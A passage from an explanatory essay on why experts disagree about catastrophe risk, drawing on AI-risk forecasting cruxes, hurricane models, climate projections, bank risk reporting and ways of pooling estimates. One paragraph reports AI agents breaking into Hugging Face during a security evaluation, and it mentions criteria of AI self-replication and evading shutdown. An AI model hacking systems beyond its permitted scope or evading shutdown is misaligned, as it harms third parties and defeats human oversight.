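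The mathematical crux covered the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a $1 million award. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the one on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*. In November, mathematicians using AI proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Both groups of 2023 participants had thought such a result unlikely by 2030. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's newer panel still gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of these problems by 2040. But the 2023 participants had also said that such a result would hardly change their estimates of the risk, so this large surprise about AI's ability should do little to narrow their disagreement.

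AI has also nearly caught up with skilled human forecasters. On the forecasting site Metaculus, professional forecasters led the best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), the lead had fallen to 0.26 points, a statistical tie. Those results compare a team of bots with a team of people. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged that AI was still far behind the professionals in May 2026 on another Metaculus comparison. The crux requires a specific test of 100 questions in 2030.

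Autonomous hacking is a qualifying behavior under the power-seeking crux. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The crux resolves only if the developer also tries to disable or destroy the system afterwards. The testing crux is open because a June 2026 executive order set up only a "voluntary framework" for government access to new models, although *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as de facto licensing.

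The Hugging Face attack also bears on the METR crux, but hacking another company's computers doesn't show that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that some of the crux's criteria were much harder to meet than others, so people may disagree about whether a partial success counts. By the participants' own estimates, even an undisputed finding would leave them far apart, with the median skeptic rising tenfold to 1% and the median concerned participant at 25%.

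## Whether track records can settle the disagreement

Analysts who still disagree after arguing can wait to see whose forecasts come true. For rare disasters, the wait is so long that analysts usually test each other on easier questions and hope the results carry over to tail probabilities.

### How long the wait would be

Suppose one analyst puts the annual chance of a disaster at 1% and another puts it at 0.5%. A year with a disaster is twice as likely if the first is right, so it doubles the odds in favor of 1%. A quiet year is slightly more likely if the second is right, so it lowers those odds by about half a percent. Logarithms turn these multiplications into sums. If the true chance is 1%, the log of the odds rises each year by an average of

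0.01 × ln(0.01/0.005) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.995) ≈ 0.00194

An observer who starts out undecided needs a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, to reach odds of 20 to 1. That takes about 1,500 years. If the true chance is 0.5%, the log of the odds in favor of 0.5% rises each year by an average of

0.005 × ln(0.005/0.01) + 0.995 × ln(0.995/0.99) ≈ 0.00155

and reaching 20 to 1 takes about 1,900 years.

A record of that length can mislead by chance. If the true rate is 1% a year, 1,500 years should bring about 15 disasters, which would favor that rate by odds of about 18 to 1. But there is a 12% chance of ten or fewer, in which case the record would favor the wrong rate.

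The wait grows in proportion to the event's rarity, so favoring 0.1% over 0.05% would take about 15,500 years. It shrinks when the analysts' estimates are further apart. In the shuttle dispute, engineers put the risk at 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. Evidence favoring the correct estimate by 20 to 1 would take an average of 51 flights if the engineers were right and 300 if the managers were.

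The Texas record should be long enough for one comparison of this kind. Of the four hurricane models that Aon compared, model D produces a gust above 170 mph every 20 years and model B every 134 years. Favoring the correct model by 20 to 1 should take, on average, 56 years of records if D is right and 102 if B is right. The record covers 125 years, but the slides attached to Murphy's memo give only an estimate of two or three such storms. Two would favor model B by about 5 to 1, while three would favor model D by 1.4 to 1, so the result depends on whether one doubtful storm counts.

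Analysts can shorten the wait by pooling regions. If 20 independent regions all have the same annual chance of disaster, they supply 20 years of observation every year, and the 1,500 years become 77. Neighboring regions often have their disasters together, though. If the correlation between any two of n regions is ρ, they are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 regions and a correlation of 0.2, that is 4.2 regions, and the wait is about 370 years. Adding more regions helps very little, because at that correlation even an unlimited number is worth only five.

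The Texas coast is an example of such overlap. Aon examined several models, and in one of them 96% of hurricanes that make landfall in Brazoria County also cause losses in neighboring Galveston County. In another, 99% do. Treating the two counties as separate observations would often count the same storm twice. Pooling distant coasts avoids this, but analysts then have to agree that those coasts belong in the same reference class as Texas.

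### Hurricane losses

Insurers can get faster feedback by running a recent hurricane through a model and comparing the modeled loss with what they paid. Aon used three models to do this for the hurricanes that struck the United States from 2017 to 2022. The table gives actual losses divided by modeled losses, so 1.4 means insurers lost 40% more than the model calculated.

| Type of insurer | Lowest model | Highest model | Blend of the three |
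|---|---|---|---|
| National | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Regional | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Specialty commercial | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Global | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| All | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The type of insurer made more difference than the choice of model. A global insurer lost about twice what the blend of models predicted, while a regional one lost 10% more than predicted. Both used the same models for the same period, so much of the difference must come from the buildings they insured, their policies and their records.

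Aon lists several causes that lie outside the models. Insurers spend money on investigating and settling claims. They may have recorded a building's value below its rebuilding cost, so the calculation starts from too low a figure. Some losses come from perils or types of coverage that the model omits, and insurers sometimes pay for damage that a policy was meant to exclude (*coverage leakage*). Aon also includes differences between the modeled and actual area of damaging wind, although an insurer might reasonably count those as model errors. If claims handling adds 15%, as TWIA assumes, it alone would explain the fall from 1.4 to about 1.2.

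An insurer could respond by multiplying every modeled loss by 1.4. In Cotality's Texas results, this would roughly double the chance of exceeding a given amount around the 100-year loss, and multiply it by about five beyond the 1,000-year loss, where the curve is steeper. The correction would therefore have its largest effect where Aon's study provides the least evidence for it.

The correction also varies from storm to storm. TWIA's loss from Hurricane Ike, adjusted for changes since the storm, is $4.2 billion, which is 2.6 times Verisk's model estimate for a repeat of the storm and 3.8 times the Moody's RMS estimate. For Hurricane Harvey, the adjusted loss of $2.0 billion is 20% below Verisk's estimate and 31% above the Moody's RMS estimate.

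Actuarial Post's *Performance of industry loss estimates under the microscope* describes a study by the reinsurance broker JLT Re, which reviewed modeling firms' loss estimates for major hurricanes since 2004. The estimates were fairly accurate for wind storms with moderate losses but poor for Katrina, Ike and Sandy, where factors the models left out caused a large part of the losses, possibly most.

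Those failures are one reason why a model's accuracy on moderate storms is weak evidence of its accuracy on the 1,000-year loss. A disaster that floods a large city can cause kinds of damage that smaller storms never do. These comparisons also start with a storm that has already happened, so they test how well a model converts wind into losses but not its estimate of how often such winds occur. The period from 2004 to 2022 had only about a 2% chance of including any given insurer's 1,000-year loss. In Florida, the public model and Moody's RMS's model differ by 14% on the 20-year loss and by a factor of 2.4 on the 1,000-year loss, so a couple of decades of ordinary bad years would be consistent with both.

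JLT Re adds that the firms have recalibrated their models after these misses and included perils they used to omit. This probably improves the models, but it means that part of the track record comes from models no longer in use.

### Projections of warming

Climate scientists have a longer record to check, because they have published projections of global temperature since the early 1970s. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 of these projections with the warming that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, meaning that the 95% range for the difference between projection and observation included zero. Four of the others projected too much warming and three too little.

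A projection can fail because the model has the climate wrong or because people emit more or less than the modelers assumed. To separate these, Hausfather and colleagues also calculated the warming per unit of heating:

implied transient response = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in heating)

Their figure for the heating from doubled carbon dioxide is 3.7 watts per square meter. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988, for example, overstated the later warming by about 54%, but it had assumed that heating would grow 27% faster than it did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty.

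This is a good record, especially for projections made when the world seemed to have been cooling. But some of the early successes were partly accidental. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time it takes to warm the oceans, which made the air warm too readily, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the heating too small, so the two errors roughly canceled. The evaluation did reveal the error in one 1971 projection, which used a model with an unusually low ECS and showed too little warming on both measures.

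The record says less about high values of ECS, because warming so far also depends on how fast the oceans take up heat. Even McKitrick (2020), writing as a critic, divides a projection into future heating and a transient sensitivity that depends on both ECS and ocean heat uptake. In a simple version, with L as before and k for the heat the oceans absorb per degree of warming,

transient response = 4 / (L + k), while ECS = 4 / L

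The table gives the ECS that follows from each transient response, using two illustrative values of k.

| Transient response | ECS if k = 0.8 | ECS if k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 2.1°C | 2.6°C |
| 1.9°C | 3.1°C | 4.0°C |
| 2.3°C | 4.3°C | 6.3°C |

Changing k shifts the values in the top row by half a degree and those in the bottom row by two degrees. A model that projected recent warming correctly could therefore have either a moderate ECS or a high ECS with oceans that take up more heat. Uncertainty about aerosol cooling makes these two cases even harder to tell apart.

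A few more years of data have made little difference, since the range that Boardman and colleagues found with temperatures through 2024 was still wide. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, cited the results of Hausfather and colleagues as a reason for more confidence in the models, but acknowledged "real uncertainties in future warming associated with climate sensitivity".

### Near-term forecasts about AI

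When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the Persuasion Tournament in 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability the two groups had given to the AI progress that occurred. The benchmarks for that progress include MATH, a set of competition math problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages.

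| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more than the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four probably happened because language models improved quickly in general. If they count as one surprise, the evidence favors the experts by only about 3 to 1.

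The experts' advantage disappeared over the full set of questions. They had also expected faster progress in climate technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain.

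The correlations between participants' accuracy and their forecasts of existential risk were all close to zero. A modest relationship could still have gone undetected, though probably not a strong one. With at most 169 participants, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.08, and scores from 38 partly overlapping questions are a noisy measure of skill, which pushes any correlation toward zero.

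Later results confirm that most forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on its newer panel expected AI to reach 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. A model did so soon after the survey closed. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. "AI 2027" also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%.

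### From short-range skill to the tail

People who would give more weight to forecasters with good short-range records can point out that such skill is real. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that the company's forecasters beat a large prediction market on 16 elections, though the company was scoring its own product. Over longer periods, *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* found that simple statistical models were reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead.

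Their best argument is that short-range and long-range forecasts can depend on the same beliefs. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will progress slowly, with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and a 20% chance that it will progress fast, with a 10% risk. The total risk is 2.1%. If the next few years' results favor fast progress by 10 to 1, the probability of fast progress rises to 71% and the total risk to 7.2%. A forecaster who has been surprised in the same direction several times and hasn't changed their long-range estimate should be able to explain why. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one such pattern. In contests on AI benchmarks that began in 2021, superforecasters underestimated progress the most and were still doing so in the second year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

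This argument only works if the forecaster thinks the risk depends on how fast AI progresses. The participants in the adversarial collaboration mostly didn't, since both groups expected their estimates to change very little if AI solved a famous mathematical problem. So by their own account of what the risk depends on, forecasters can be badly wrong about AI's abilities and lose very little credibility on whether it will kill everyone.

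The bigger problem is that ordinary scoring barely registers errors in the tail. The Brier score, which Good Judgment used, is based on the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 1% chance and someone says 0.1%, the expected penalty for this tenfold error is

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

Good Judgment's margin in the Senate races was 0.015, on the order of a hundred times larger. A forecaster could be excellent at elections and wrong by a factor of ten about every rare disaster, and the error would hardly affect their scores.

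As long as a disaster hasn't happened, whoever gave it the lowest probability has the best score. In the Persuasion Tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. That rule would also have done well on shuttle flights until the Challenger disaster in January 1986, but after human extinction nobody would be alive to correct the scores.

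With enough questions, researchers can at least test whether events forecast at 1% happen about 1% of the time. By the arithmetic above, about 1,500 independent questions should favor a true rate of 1% over 0.5% by 20 to 1. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved forecasts, which matched actual frequencies well overall but were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas. Good calibration across ordinary questions therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on the most consequential ones.

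Skill may not transfer between subjects either. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people predicted AI's technical progress well by extending trends, but did much worse on politics and culture. In 2021, one of them correctly predicted chatbots and AI agents but also expected the internet to split along ideological lines. "AI 2027" described China centralizing its AI laboratories by mid-2026, which did not happen. The risk of catastrophe depends on how governments and companies respond as well as on what AI can do, so a good record on benchmarks is evidence of only part of the skill needed to estimate it. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that we don't yet know how quickly forecasting skill fades on unfamiliar kinds of question.

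Overall, the evidence supports relying on a forecaster's record for questions like those they were scored on. Track records are a good reason to discount superforecasters' dates for AI milestones, but a weak reason to prefer anyone's probability of extinction. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such risks comes slowly and that good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

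The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

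## Evidence on incentives

Track records seldom settle who is right about a rare disaster, so people often ask who gains from each estimate. That is a reasonable question, but knowing who gains proves little, because an honest analyst with a different prior could report the same number as a biased one. To show that incentives matter, researchers have to hold the risk fixed and vary what analysts stand to gain or lose.

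### Four ways a stake can change a number

Suppose an insurer would benefit from a low estimate of its 100-year loss. It could get one in at least four ways.

- *Shading.* Its analyst believes the loss is $7 billion and reports $6 billion.
- *Choosing a convenient model.* The analyst runs several respectable models and submits the lowest result.
- *Selection.* The insurer hires analysts whose honest estimates are low.
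- *Motivated reasoning.* The analyst wants the right answer, but checks high results for mistakes more carefully than low ones.

Of the four, only shading requires someone to report a number they don't believe, and it may not be the most powerful. The Texas windstorm insurer could cut its stated chance of a $20 billion year by a factor of nine by switching from Verisk's model to Cotality's, and it could give respectable reasons for the switch.

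### Banks that lend to the same borrower

The best evidence comes from banking, where several banks often share one loan. Under the international Basel II rules, a large bank can use its own estimate of a borrower's chance of default to calculate how much capital it must hold against the loan. A lower estimate reduces the capital required, which matters most to a bank that is short of capital.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the default probabilities that different banks reported to American regulators for the same borrower. The working paper, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), covers 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. For each loan and quarter, they calculated

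deviation = the bank's default probability − the median among the reporting banks

Some banks consistently estimated lower default probabilities than others, with bank averages ranging from 25% below the median to 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. A Tier 1 ratio (core capital divided by risk-weighted assets) one percentage point lower was associated with default probabilities about 0.07 percentage points lower, compared with a median default probability of only 0.7%. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with unusually low and unusually high capital was about one percentage point.

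Such differences are worth money because they change how much capital a bank must hold. For a typical loan, lowering the default probability from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the risk-weighted value from 90% to 75% of the loan. If the bank must hold 8% of that value as capital, it needs $6 million instead of $7.2 million for a $100 million loan.

A link between capital and low estimates could have innocent causes, and Plosser and Santos tested several.

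| Other explanation | Why they doubt it |
|---|---|
| Reporting low risk changes the capital ratio | It would raise the ratio, so low estimates would go with high capital |
| Weak banks are bad at estimating risk | Poor skill should cause errors in both directions |
| Some banks are always more relaxed about risk | The link also appears when each bank is compared with itself over time |
| Weak banks join only the loans they think are safe | The link is stronger among banks that arranged the loan, which have less choice about joining |

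The link was also stronger for large loans, risky loans and loans to private companies, which outsiders know less about. In these cases, a bank has more to gain or more room for discretion.

Interest rates provide a further test, because a bank that sincerely thinks a borrower is safe should charge a lower rate. Banks with less capital charged more interest for each unit of risk they reported, and their reported risks explained less of the variation in their interest rates. These banks seem to have set rates using information that they left out of their reports, which is hard to reconcile with sincere optimism. However, only eight banks had enough loans for this test, and some of the results were weakly significant.

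Nobody assigned capital to the banks at random, so a bank whose attitude to risk changed at the same time as its capital could still produce the pattern. Some banks were also in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital. Because the benchmark is the other banks' median, the comparison doesn't show whose estimates were accurate. If every bank had understated risk by the same amount, the comparison would have shown no difference.

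A German study by Markus Behn and colleagues, which Plosser and Santos describe, compared the default probabilities banks reported with actual defaults. Banks reported lower probabilities for loans whose capital requirements depended on the bank's own model than for loans under fixed rules, but the loans with the lower reported probabilities defaulted more often.

### Checking reported risk against trading losses

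Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, also compared reports with outcomes. Banks report a *value-at-risk* for their trading, a loss they expect to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. Regulators set the capital requirement at three to four times a version of this figure. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank that reports accurately should lose more than its figure on 0.63 days a quarter on average. This holds however much risk the bank takes, since a riskier bank should report a higher figure.

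The sample has 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks between 2002 and 2013. Banks averaged 0.54 excess losses a quarter overall, close to the target, but the average was 0.09 before 2007 and 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. After adjusting for differences between banks and for conditions that affected all banks in a given quarter, Begley and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation fall in a bank's equity was followed by 1.17 more excess losses in the next quarter. They estimate that this corresponds to understating risk by about 20%.

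The main rival explanation is that some banks had bad models, which failed in the crisis just as those banks were losing capital. Begley and colleagues tested this using a threshold in the rules. A bank with up to four excess losses in a year is in the regulators' green zone. A fifth puts it in the yellow zone, where it faces extra scrutiny and usually a higher capital charge. A bank therefore has a strong reason to be careful when it is about to cross the threshold, but less to lose from understating its risk once it has crossed.

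Banks expected to end up in the yellow zone averaged 2.38 excess losses in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for those expected to stay in the green zone. Among banks close to the threshold, the averages were 2.48 and 0.50. But the yellow group had only 24 observations. Several recent excess losses are also evidence of a bad model, so we would expect more even from an honest bank. The test assumes model quality doesn't jump at the threshold, which is plausible but hard to confirm with so few cases.

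Banks can also lower the risk they report by choosing a less conservative model and then following it faithfully. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method and the length of the historical record banks used, and that banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods.

All of this is good evidence that incentives affect risk estimates, but the trading losses are far more common than catastrophes, so understating them is easier to detect. If daily results follow a normal curve and a bank understates its value-at-risk by 20%, its losses will exceed the stated figure about eight times a year instead of 2.5, and a regulator could notice within a year or two. If an insurer understates its 100-year loss by 20%, and the chance of exceeding a loss falls with the square of its size, roughly as in Cotality's Texas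 results, the annual chance of exceeding the stated loss is 1.56% instead of 1%. By the method used for track records, it would take about 2,200 years of loss data to favor the true rate by 20 to 1.

### Shopping for a catastrophe model

Most of the evidence from insurance is about how companies behave, and much of it is anecdotal. PropertyCasualty360's *Cat Model Games Worry Prognosticators* (2006) quotes Richard Clinton, president of the modeling firm Eqecat, who saw "good potential for gaming these models". Rating agencies, which judge whether insurers can pay their claims, accepted loss estimates from whatever model an insurer used. Clinton's concern was that an insurer could show the agency its lowest estimate and set prices with other models. Karen Clark, then head of the rival firm AIR Worldwide, said many companies preferred other European storm models to AIR's because they indicated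 lower prices. Clark may have been right, but she had a commercial interest in that explanation because those companies had chosen a competitor's product.

A PropertyCasualty360 article, citing unnamed experts, reported that companies choose the model result that best suits their purpose, such as buying reinsurance, pleasing a rating agency or persuading a regulator to allow higher prices. In a September 2011 press release quoted in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Property Catastrophe Model Blending* (2013), the rating agency Standard & Poor's referred to "the perceived issue of 'model shopping'". According to Artemis' *S&P*, the statement concerned catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. Every such bond had until then relied on a single model. A sponsor who wants a good rating therefore has a reason to look for the model that gives the lowest chance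 of a payout. Standard & Poor's recommended using several models but didn't require it, and it called the issue "perceived" without claiming that model shopping was common.

These accounts don't show how many insurers shop for models or how much they gain. Using different results for different purposes can also be legitimate. Clark argued that regulators were unlikely to approve price increases based on short-term hurricane rates, but that an insurer could use those rates to decide how much reinsurance to buy. Researchers could look for shopping by adapting the banking design to check whether insurers with less capital tend to choose the model that gives the lowest loss estimate for the buildings they insure.

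Rating agencies have made it harder to choose a catastrophe model for its low estimates, but their rules also create incentives that push estimates upward, whether or not the higher model is better. Claims Journal (2006) reports that when a modeling firm offered two views of a catastrophe bond's risk that year, Standard & Poor's used the more conservative one. Standard & Poor's *Global Reinsurance Highlights* (2011) explains that an insurer would get a lower score for rejecting a new model because the modeled losses seemed unreasonably high, unless it could justify the rejection well.

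### Who gained from the five-year hurricane forecast

The best-documented dispute over motives in catastrophe modeling concerns near-term hurricane rates, which forecast hurricane frequency over the next few years instead of using the long-run average. *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010), a newspaper investigation, describes how Risk Management Solutions (RMS, now Moody's RMS) introduced them. In October 2005, about six weeks after Hurricane Katrina, RMS gathered four scientists in Bermuda and asked how many hurricanes to expect from 2006 to 2010. All four gave estimates above the historical average, and RMS took the mean, which raised the expected number of major hurricanes striking the United States from 0.63 to 0.90 a year.

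The Society of Actuaries (2009) reports that the five-year hurricane model from Risk Management Solutions (RMS) raised estimates of average annual losses by nearly 50% in Florida, the Gulf and the Southeast. RMS recommended the model for all standard uses, including by regulators. The company said in Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006) that it had consulted all segments of the insurance industry, which were also its customers.

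Reinsurers could charge more under the new rates. St. John found that at least half a dozen were already using them in January 2006, months before RMS released the finished model. State Farm's Florida company raised its estimate of potential hurricane losses by $1.5 billion and bought more reinsurance from its own parent, which led it to raise customers' premiums by 47%. But insurers also lost from the change. After the rating agency A.M. Best adopted the five-year model for its stress test, the industry needed another $82 billion to pass.

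Critics objected to the method as well as the motive. According to St. John, all four scientists were among those who believed hurricane activity was rising, so RMS could have got a high average even though each of them was sincere. One of them, Jim Elsner, said "we were just winging it" and that the group had no time to discuss where the storms would go. Claims Journal's *RMS Defends ‘Near Term’ Hurricane Model, Denies Collusion* (2007) reports that two consumer advocates accused RMS of becoming a vehicle for "collusive pricing". Florida's reviewers questioned how RMS had chosen the experts and some of what it had asked them. RMS withdrew the model from review that May, according to Claims Journal's *RMS Withdraws Five-Year Hurricane Model from Florida* (2007).

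RMS replied that its model was based entirely on science and that researchers widely agreed hurricane activity had increased since 1995. Its chief executive, Hemant Shah, accused Florida of suppressing a credible view of risk to keep insurance affordable. Shah had a point, since a state regulator may benefit from a low estimate and a reinsurer from a high one. The Royal Gazette reported that, according to an RMS spokeswoman, Elsner felt the newspaper had exaggerated his concerns. Another of the four scientists, Tom Knutson, told St. John he would give the same assessment again.

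RMS's near-term model implied at least 11 hurricane landfalls in the United States from 2006 to 2010, and there were four. If hurricanes arrive independently and the five-year average is 11, the chance of four or fewer is only 1.5%. But the long-term rate also did poorly. One model in the Casualty Actuarial Society's slides has a long-term rate of 1.76 landfalls a year, or 8.8 in five years, which gives a 6% chance of four or fewer. The count of four favors the long-term rate over the near-term rate by less than 4 to 1, and it doesn't show why RMS preferred the higher one.

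The response to a lower forecast is better evidence of motive. In 2008 RMS asked seven experts to rank 39 statistical models, and the expected number of major hurricanes dropped from 0.9 to 0.8 a year. John DeMartini, a reinsurance broker, told St. John that many companies had been "quick to adopt near-term when it raised loss estimates" but set the reduction aside. If they had trusted the method, they should have accepted both results. This is one broker's impression, and it concerns the model's users more than RMS. Guy Carpenter's *Catastrophe Modeling* (2012) found many primary insurers uncomfortable with near-term rates and more of them using long-term rates for planning and pricing, which doesn't fit the idea that the industry always wants the higher number.

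In 2021 Texas legislators barred the state's windstorm insurer, TWIA, from buying reinsurance from firms that help run its models, to prevent a possible conflict of interest. The rule covers models used to set premiums and to estimate the probable maximum loss (Texas Department of Insurance, *Texas Windstorm Insurance Association Overview*, 2026). It applies to any insurer or broker "involved in the execution" of the model (Texas Legislature, *2024 Texas Statutes*, 2024). Without the rule, a broker could estimate a high loss and then earn a commission on the extra reinsurance. The law removes that incentive without requiring proof that anyone has acted on it. TWIA may still prefer a convenient model, and a modeling firm may still want to please its other customers.

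### Did incentives produce the shuttle estimates?

Shuttle managers' estimate of the risk of catastrophic failure was 1,000 times lower than the engineers'. Feynman offered two possible explanations. The managers may have understated the risk to protect NASA's funding, or they may have sincerely believed their estimate, which would mean they had hardly communicated with their own engineers.

A favorable reference class can't explain the gap. Before Challenger's last flight, the United States had flown 31 crewed missions from Mercury to Apollo-Soyuz and 24 shuttle missions without losing a crew in flight. With a flat prior, those 55 safe flights give a risk of about 1 in 55 per flight. To reach 1 in 100,000, the managers needed a very strong belief that the shuttle itself was reliable.

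Feynman describes one way shuttle officials may have formed their view of the risk. Hot gas had eroded a rubber seal by a third of its radius, and tests suggested the seal would fail only after a full radius had eroded. Officials concluded that they had a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong. The officials could have made this mistake about model structure sincerely, though people who needed the shuttle to fly may have found it easier to accept.

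Feynman also praised the group that checked the shuttle's software and saw no sign that its members were gradually fooling themselves. That group worked for the same agency and depended on the same funding. NASA's own engineers also gave a far higher risk of engine failure than the manufacturer's engineers did. So an interest in the shuttle's survival wasn't enough to produce a low estimate. The pressure may have been greater for managers, who had to defend the launch schedule, but nobody varied that pressure while keeping the rest of their job the same, so the case doesn't show how much of the factor of 1,000 came from incentives.

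### Political views and research results

Analysts can have non-financial stakes in a result. In *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty* (2022), Nate Breznau and colleagues asked 73 teams to use the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The researchers' prior beliefs explained very little of this variation, and more than 95% of it remained unexplained.

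In *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (2024), George Borjas and Breznau reanalyzed the results from 71 of the experiment's teams. The organizers had asked the researchers for their views on immigration policy before they began. Teams that favored immigration tended to find that it increased support for social programs, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. Borjas and Breznau traced the difference to how the teams built their statistical models. Other participants, who didn't know whose work they were judging, gave lower ratings to the methods of the teams with the strongest views.

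The two results are compatible. Suppose two equally large camps have average results that differ by half the standard deviation within each camp. Camp membership then explains only about 6% of the total variation, because results vary so much within each camp. Political views can therefore shift the average result and still be a poor predictor of any one team's result.

This study holds the data fixed, but it doesn't vary the stake the way the banking studies do. Nobody assigned the researchers their political views, which may go along with different training or different honest beliefs about how voters behave. Borjas and Breznau show that views and modeling choices are connected, but the connection could come from motives, if teams choose models that give welcome answers, or from priors, if they choose models that fit what they already thought about immigration.

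### Stakes in AI risk

Each side in the dispute over AI risk accuses the other of having something to gain. AI companies benefit from a low estimate if it keeps regulators away. Critics also accuse them of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful and to encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Safety organizations and their staff depend on donors who think the risk is serious and whose reputations are tied to that view. Forecasters have a reason to give low estimates, which score best until a catastrophe happens. Anyone who has published an estimate may also be embarrassed to change it.

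These accusations are too flexible to explain much. If a company's interests can account for both a high and a low estimate, they don't help us judge the one it gives. Funding doesn't reliably predict the answer either. Open Philanthropy, which supports work on AI safety, paid for the adversarial collaboration, and the skeptics in it still gave very low estimates.

Selection into jobs could produce large differences between groups without biasing anyone. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 informed people put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the other 9,000 put it at 1%. If 10% of the worried people take jobs in AI safety but only 0.1% of the others do, the field will have 100 worried workers and nine unworried ones. Their average estimate will be about 18%, compared with 2.9% in the whole group, though nobody has changed their mind. Companies that build AI may attract unworried people in the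 same way. A survey that compares the estimates of people at different employers can't separate this selection from the effect of working there.

None of the surveys and debates on AI risk described earlier varied the participants' stakes while holding the question fixed. Researchers could start by asking people for their estimates before and after they move between universities, AI companies and safety groups, much as Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself. But people choose when to move, and they may do so because they have changed their minds. A cleaner test would give paid consultants the same dossier and randomly tell half of them that the client is an AI company and the other half that it is a safety group. If the two groups' median estimates were 1% and 2%, the client would account for a factor of two, which would be a real bias but small beside the 170-fold gap that remained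 between the skeptics and the concerned participants.

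## Combining divergent estimates into one number

A decision-maker can know why estimates differ and still not know which one to use. An insurer, for example, has to raise a definite sum before hurricane season even if its modelers disagree. Many institutions respond by *pooling* the estimates, or combining them with a formula. For rare events, two reasonable formulas can give answers that differ by a factor of six.

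### Two ways to average a probability

The *linear pool* is an ordinary weighted average. If the analysts' probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, and their weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to one, then

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The *geometric mean of odds* uses each analyst's odds, o = p / (1 − p), instead:

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × …

Dividing the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds turns them back into a probability.

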